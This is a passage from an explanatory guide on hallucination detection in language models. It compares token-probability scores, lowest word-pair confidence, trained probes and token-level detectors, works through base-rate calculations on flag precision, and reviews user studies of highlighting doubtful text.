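| PopQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 78.2% | 86.7% | 89.5% |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 77.8% | 79.4% |
| TriviaQA | Mistral 7B | 69.6% | 72.4% | 72.7% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 77.4% | 74.1% | 77.2% |

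On average, the first token scored 82.0% and agreement 79.3%. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six rows, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as roughly equal. This is still a good result for the first token, because agreement requires 11 answers instead of one, plus another model to compare their meanings.

The two methods also measure much the same thing. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.67, and combining them raised the AUROC by only about 2 percentage points over the first token alone. Sampling seems largely to measure how the probability was spread at the start of the answer, but it takes more computation.

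The first-token score almost never produces ties, which may explain part of its small lead. With ten samples, agreement can take only 11 values, so many pairs of right and wrong answers get the same score and count as half.

The study's limits matter a lot to readers of ordinary chatbot output. It covered short English answers that three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, gave from memory. The method gives one number per answer, so it can't locate a false date within a biography. Gabriel and Wang also don't expect it to catch falsehoods to which the model gives a high probability.

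The published formula uses the 100 most likely candidates, but a developer interface may return 20 or fewer. The same calculation can be done with 20, though Gabriel and Wang tested it only with 100.

#### The least likely pair of words

In a long response, the average score can hide a doubtful phrase, and the lowest token may be just an unusual word. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, propose something in between. They average the token probabilities within each word, then average each pair of neighbouring words, and keep the lowest pair:

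$$C = \min_k \frac{q_k + q_{k+1}}{2}$$

where $q_k$ is the average token probability in word $k$.

Suppose an odd but harmless adjective scores 0.01 and the word next to it scores 0.95. The pair averages 0.48. If two other neighbouring words score 0.20 and 0.10, that pair averages 0.15. The second pair is more suspicious, even though the first contains the lowest-scoring token.

The researchers tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table compares AUROCs for the length-normalised mean, the lowest token and the lowest pair. The first four rows are averages over all four models, and the HotpotQA and FELM rows are averages over three.

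| Text | Mean | Lowest token | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81.3% | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| Natural Questions | 70.2% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| SQuAD (answers from a passage) | 49.8% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| CoQA (answers from a passage) | 46.9% | 68.9% | 76.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 65.3% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| FELM (open-ended responses) | 57.3% | 49.0% | 59.6% |
| RAGTruth (responses based on documents) | 47.3% | 42.8% | 58.7% |

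The bottom two rows are closest to what a chatbot user reads, and no method is far above 50% on them. They are also the only rows where people marked the errors. In RAGTruth, an error is anything the supplied documents contradict or don't support. For FELM, the researchers used the workaround described above and had three open models score finished responses.

The large gains on SQuAD and CoQA may be partly due to the grading. The researchers compared each response with a short reference answer, so a correct answer inside a long, fluent sentence could be marked wrong. Such a sentence has a high average score, which would explain why the mean predicts correctness worse than guessing. It also contains more word pairs, so at least one is more likely to have a low score, which would make the new method look better than it is.

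Scoring a response by its lowest pair works less well on longer responses. With cutoffs that caught 80% of the wrong answers, the method also flagged 30% of the right answers among the shortest responses and 71% among the longest.

Scoring by pairs of tokens is also less robust than the main results suggest. The AUROC on RAGTruth falls from 58.7% to 38.3% if each pair is scored by its geometric mean instead of its ordinary average. Averaging over each sentence and taking the lowest average raises it to 67.1% but does much worse on short answers, so no single window seems to suit both. On SimpleQA, whose questions are deliberately hard, the lowest pair reached 51.8% with the one model tested, compared with 61.5% for the lowest token.

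A cutoff chosen for one kind of question doesn't transfer well to others. When the best cutoff from one set of questions was applied to the other sets, scoring answers by their lowest-probability pair of tokens gave 69% accuracy, and scoring them by their lowest-probability token gave 64%. These figures average the accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers, so guessing would give 50%. Anyone who uses a fixed cutoff should test it on their own kind of text first.

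#### Does the lowest score point to the error?

A reader who sees tokens coloured by score will look at the darkest, lowest-scoring one. That token overlapped the part people had marked as wrong in only 1% of the 411 RAGTruth responses that contained an error. The lowest-scoring pair did so in 14%, and at least one of the three lowest-scoring pairs did in 36%.

A figure of 1% is surprisingly low, since even a randomly chosen token should sometimes fall inside an error. The lowest-scoring token probably most often reflects phrasing, such as an unexpected way to start a sentence.

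Qiao and colleagues describe a response about Vietnam and India in which a model wrote "France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War", although according to the documents, India opposed American involvement. The pair "opposed Indian" had an average probability of only about 0.3%, and their method rated the response riskier than 99.9% of comparable ones. The mean for the whole response, about 0.69, looked unremarkable.

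The other response gave a temperature and a time for baking hard-boiled eggs in an oven, but the documents contained no oven instructions. Its mean was about 0.86, and both methods rated it among the safest 1%. Its lowest-scoring pair was "Based on", which was unrelated to the error.

### Detectors trained to find errors

Token probabilities come from training a model to predict text. A detector can instead be trained to tell true statements from false ones, which is much closer to what the reader wants to know, whether a statement is true.

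Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built detectors for invented names, dates and citations:

1. They had several open models write long, detailed responses about science, famous people, court cases and other subjects.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date or citation and labelled it as supported or not.
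3. They trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the model's internal activity at each token.
4. In a stronger version, they also trained small add-ons inside the model, known as LoRA adapters.

The finished detector gives every token a score as the model writes. The highest score within a name counts as the score for the whole name. This makes sense because often only part of a phrase is wrong. In "born in 2002", the "20" may be reliable and the "02" a guess.

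The researchers scored the same names with plain token probability, so the comparison is direct. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROCs were:

| Text | Token probability | Entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual responses | 70.6% | 71.2% | 86.7% | 90.5% |
| Long medical responses | 64.5% | 64.7% | 87.3% | 90.6% |
| Trivia answers | 81.2% | 84.2% | 94.8% | 98.3% |
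| Maths solutions | 78.0% | 68.9% | 86.4% | 87.5% |

Token probability scores well above chance in every row, so it contains information about invented names. But the probes do much better, especially on long text. Semantic entropy, which requires repeated sampling, also falls short of the probes, reaching only 71.4% on the long factual responses and 60.4% on the medical ones.

The difference is even clearer at a cutoff that flags 10% of the true names. At that cutoff, token probability catches 30% of the false names in the long factual responses, while the best probe catches 72%. In the medical responses, token probability catches 24% and the best probe catches 71%.

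The probes were trained only on names and similar details, so the maths result may mean that the internal signal they pick up is broader than whether a name exists.

Obeso and colleagues don't think their detectors are reliable enough for real use. When they made Llama 3.3 70B stop and decline to answer whenever a detector flagged a token, settings that meaningfully reduced hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers. The detectors are also designed to find invented details, but many false statements link real things in the wrong way, as the sentence about France and India does.

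The labels are imperfect too. Claude's labels matched a human checker's on 84% of 50 examples. In passages where the researchers had planted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged names. Some of the detector's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

A probe needs access to a model's internal activity, which companies don't provide for their closed models. But probes trained on one open model also worked on text from another, usually with an AUROC within 2 to 4 percentage points of their result on the first model's own text. A reader could therefore run a closed model's answer through an open model and its probe. Larger models made better detectors, and text from larger models was harder to check, probably because the smaller model checking it didn't know the facts.

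Probes trained only on short answers were about 10 percentage points worse on long responses than probes trained on long responses. Good results on short trivia answers are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on longer text such as a biography.

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports better detection. It argues that a linear probe misses more complicated patterns in the model's internal activity.

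*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate small model that reads the question and the finished answer and marks wrong tokens. It doesn't use the answering model's internal activity, and it works on text from any model, including those whose scores are unavailable. The researchers trained it on mathematical solutions in which four other models had marked the errors.

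F1 measures the overlap between the marked tokens and the actual errors by combining the share of marks that are right with the share of errors that get a mark. On one set of maths problems, a detector with 0.6 billion parameters had an F1 of 64%, compared with 10% for the same model before training and 55% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times its size. The 8-billion-parameter detector scored only slightly higher, at 65%.

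The result depended on where the text came from. The large detector had trained only on solutions by GPT-4o mini, and its score fell from 65% to 41% on solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding Gemini's solutions to the training raised this only to 42%, so unfamiliarity with Gemini's text probably wasn't the main cause. On one set of programming tasks, adding code to the training raised the detector's score from 49% to 74%. Min and colleagues used GPT-5 and a second model (o3 for maths, Claude 4.5 Sonnet for code) to decide which tokens were wrong, so the scores partly measure agreement with those models. The scores are also F1 figures, which can't be compared with AUROCs.

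### How many flags are right?

Even a fairly good detector produces many false alarms when most claims are true. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. A rule flags 70% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones. (These numbers are invented.)

The rule flags 250 claims, 70 false and 180 true, so only 28% of its flags are right. Of the 750 claims it doesn't flag, 30 are false.

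The flags are still useful. A reader with time to check 250 claims would find 70 errors by checking the flagged ones and only about 25 by picking claims at random. But almost three out of four flagged claims would be true, although readers usually take a flag to mean that a claim is probably false.

If $b$ is the share of claims that are false, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.7b}{0.7b + 0.2(1-b)}$$

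The same rule therefore gives very different results on different texts:

| False claims per 1,000 | Flags | Flags that are right | Errors among unflagged claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 210 | 14 (7%) | 6 of 790 (0.8%) |
| 100 | 250 | 70 (28%) | 30 of 750 (4%) |
| 300 | 350 | 210 (60%) | 90 of 650 (14%) |

A reader rarely knows how many claims in a text are false, so they can't be sure how likely a flagged claim is to be false, even if they know how accurate the flagging rule is. As models make fewer errors, a larger share of flags will be false alarms unless the rule also improves.

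The same calculation works with the measured results for Llama 3.3 70B. Suppose again that 10% of the names in its long factual responses are false, and that the cutoff flags 10% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 names, token probability then flags 120, of which 30 are false, and misses 70 false names. The best probe flags 162, of which 72 are false, and misses 28.

If token probability were used to flag names, the unflagged names would be wrong 8% of the time instead of 10%, so the absence of a flag would give a reader very little reassurance.

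### Which errors have no flag

The 30 errors out of 100 that the invented rule misses all have high scores, so they aren't a random sample. Spurious associations are a common source of high-scoring errors.

Suppose 40 of the 100 errors come from strong associations and the other 60 from weak knowledge. If the rule flags 16 of the first kind and 54 of the second, it still flags 70 in total. But 24 of the 30 errors it misses come from strong associations, which is 80%, compared with 40% of all the errors.

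The errors that remain after a reader checks the flagged claims can be hard to catch. Associations that mislead the model often sound right to people too, as in a false claim that a computer scientist joined a computing society. The reader may also feel that the checking is done.

Qiao and colleagues measured how bad the problem is for confident errors in general. They took the RAGTruth errors in responses whose average score was at least as high as that of a typical correct response, and set each method's cutoff so that it flagged 10% of the correct responses:

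| Method | Confident errors caught | Other errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0% | 8% |
| Lowest token | 4% | 13% |
| Lowest pair | 9% | 15% |

Flagging responses at random would catch 10% of the errors at this cutoff, and all three methods do worse than that on confident errors. The study didn't separate errors caused by associations from those with other causes, but any error that gets a high score will be hard to find this way.

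Changing the score cutoff or sampling repeatedly does not reliably expose such errors, so the reader needs other evidence, usually a source that states the specific claim.

### Do highlights help people?

Colouring doubtful words is useful only if it changes what the reader does. Experiments with people have given mixed results, and the first well-known one had discouraging results for colouring based on token probabilities.

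In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues studied thirty programmers working with code suggested by an AI system. They compared suggestions with no highlights, with highlights on the lowest-probability tokens, and with highlights on the tokens that a separate prediction identified as most likely to be edited by a programmer.

Highlighting the predicted edits helped the programmers finish faster and make more targeted changes, and they preferred this version. Highlighting the low-probability tokens gave no benefit over showing plain code, probably because code contains many arbitrary choices, such as variable names, where a low probability doesn't mean that anything needs fixing.

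*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti et al., 2023) reports more encouraging results from an experiment in which people researched products with either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. People relied too much on the AI tool when it was wrong. Colour-coded highlights based on confidence made them substantially more likely to notice incorrect information, and their decisions became more accurate. The highlights marked doubtful facts that mattered to the decision, which is probably a better use for them than marking code.

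In *QE4PE* (2025), Sarti and colleagues had 42 professional translators correct machine translations. The translators saw either no highlights or highlights marking possible errors, based on human corrections, a trained detector, or the translation model's own uncertainty. The effect of the highlights depended on the subject, the language and the translator's speed. Highlights based on human corrections had only a modest advantage over automatic ones.

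That last result suggests a limit to what better detection can achieve. If highlights based on human corrections add little, the remaining difficulty is in how people use them. Professional translators may also need less help than most readers, because they can see many errors that someone reading about an unfamiliar subject would miss.

In *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), Do and colleagues asked 208 people to judge different ways of displaying factuality scores. People preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase according to its score, and they found the response easier to check than with no colours. These are opinions of the designs, so they don't show that the colours helped people find errors. Greater trust is also an improvement only if the colours are accurate.

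It is therefore too early to say that highlights generally make readers more accurate. It is also unclear whether they create false trust in unmarked text. To test this, an experiment would need to measure how often people accept an unhighlighted false claim, both when other claims in the text are highlighted and when none are.

A reader would be justified in trusting the unflagged part somewhat more. In the invented example, 4% of the claims in that part are false, compared with 10% in the whole text. But a reader who treats the unflagged part as verified trusts it too much. Colouring every phrase might reduce this risk, because no part would look as if it had passed a test, but a confident error would then appear in the most reassuring colour.

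### Reading common patterns

A score is easier to interpret when the reader also considers what kind of word it belongs to. The result is a starting point for checking a claim, but it doesn't show by itself whether the claim is true.

| Pattern | Likely reading | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Low score on a name, date or number | The model may be choosing between different facts | View the alternatives. If they are other names or dates, look the claim up in a source |
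| Low score on a connecting word or at the start of a sentence | Several wordings would fit | View the alternatives. If they don't change the claim, ignore the score |
| High score on an answer that is strongly associated with the question | The model may know the fact or may be following the association | Reword the question without the familiar cue, then find a source that states the specific claim |
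| High score late in a sentence that already contains a doubtful claim | The later words fit the earlier ones, whether or not those are true | Go back to the word that introduced the claim and check that first |

For the first two patterns, the alternatives matter more than the score. If a year has a score of 0.30 and the main alternatives are the years on either side, the uncertainty is about the date. If the main alternative is "the", the uncertainty may only be about how to phrase the sentence. When an interface doesn't return alternatives, the reader can ask the question several times and see whether the fact changes or only the wording.

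A few connecting words, such as "not", "before" and "only", matter more than the table suggests. They can reverse or limit a claim, so a low score on one of them may be as important as a low score on a date. Verbs can be just as important. In the sentence about France and the Vietnam War, the lowest-scoring pair included "opposed", and the error was about who opposed whom.

The last pattern is easy to misread, because it can make a false passage look better the longer it goes on. Suppose a model writes: "The capital of Australia is Sydney, where the federal parliament has met since 1927." The scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

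| Words | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.30 | No |
| "where the federal parliament has met" | 0.90 | No |
| "since 1927" | 0.95 | Not of Sydney |

Each score is conditional on the earlier words. Once the text has named Sydney as the capital, a sentence about the federal parliament is a natural continuation, and 1927 is the year most closely linked to the parliament's move. The high scores show that the ending fits the beginning. The only warning is the score for "Sydney", which a reader could miss by averaging the scores across the whole sentence.

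A reader can test a later claim separately by asking about it in a new conversation that leaves out the doubtful part. For example, the reader could ask, "Where has Australia's federal parliament met since 1927?" If the model answers Canberra after earlier answering Sydney, at least one of the answers must be wrong. If it answers Sydney again, the reader has learned only that the model is consistent, and still needs to check a source.
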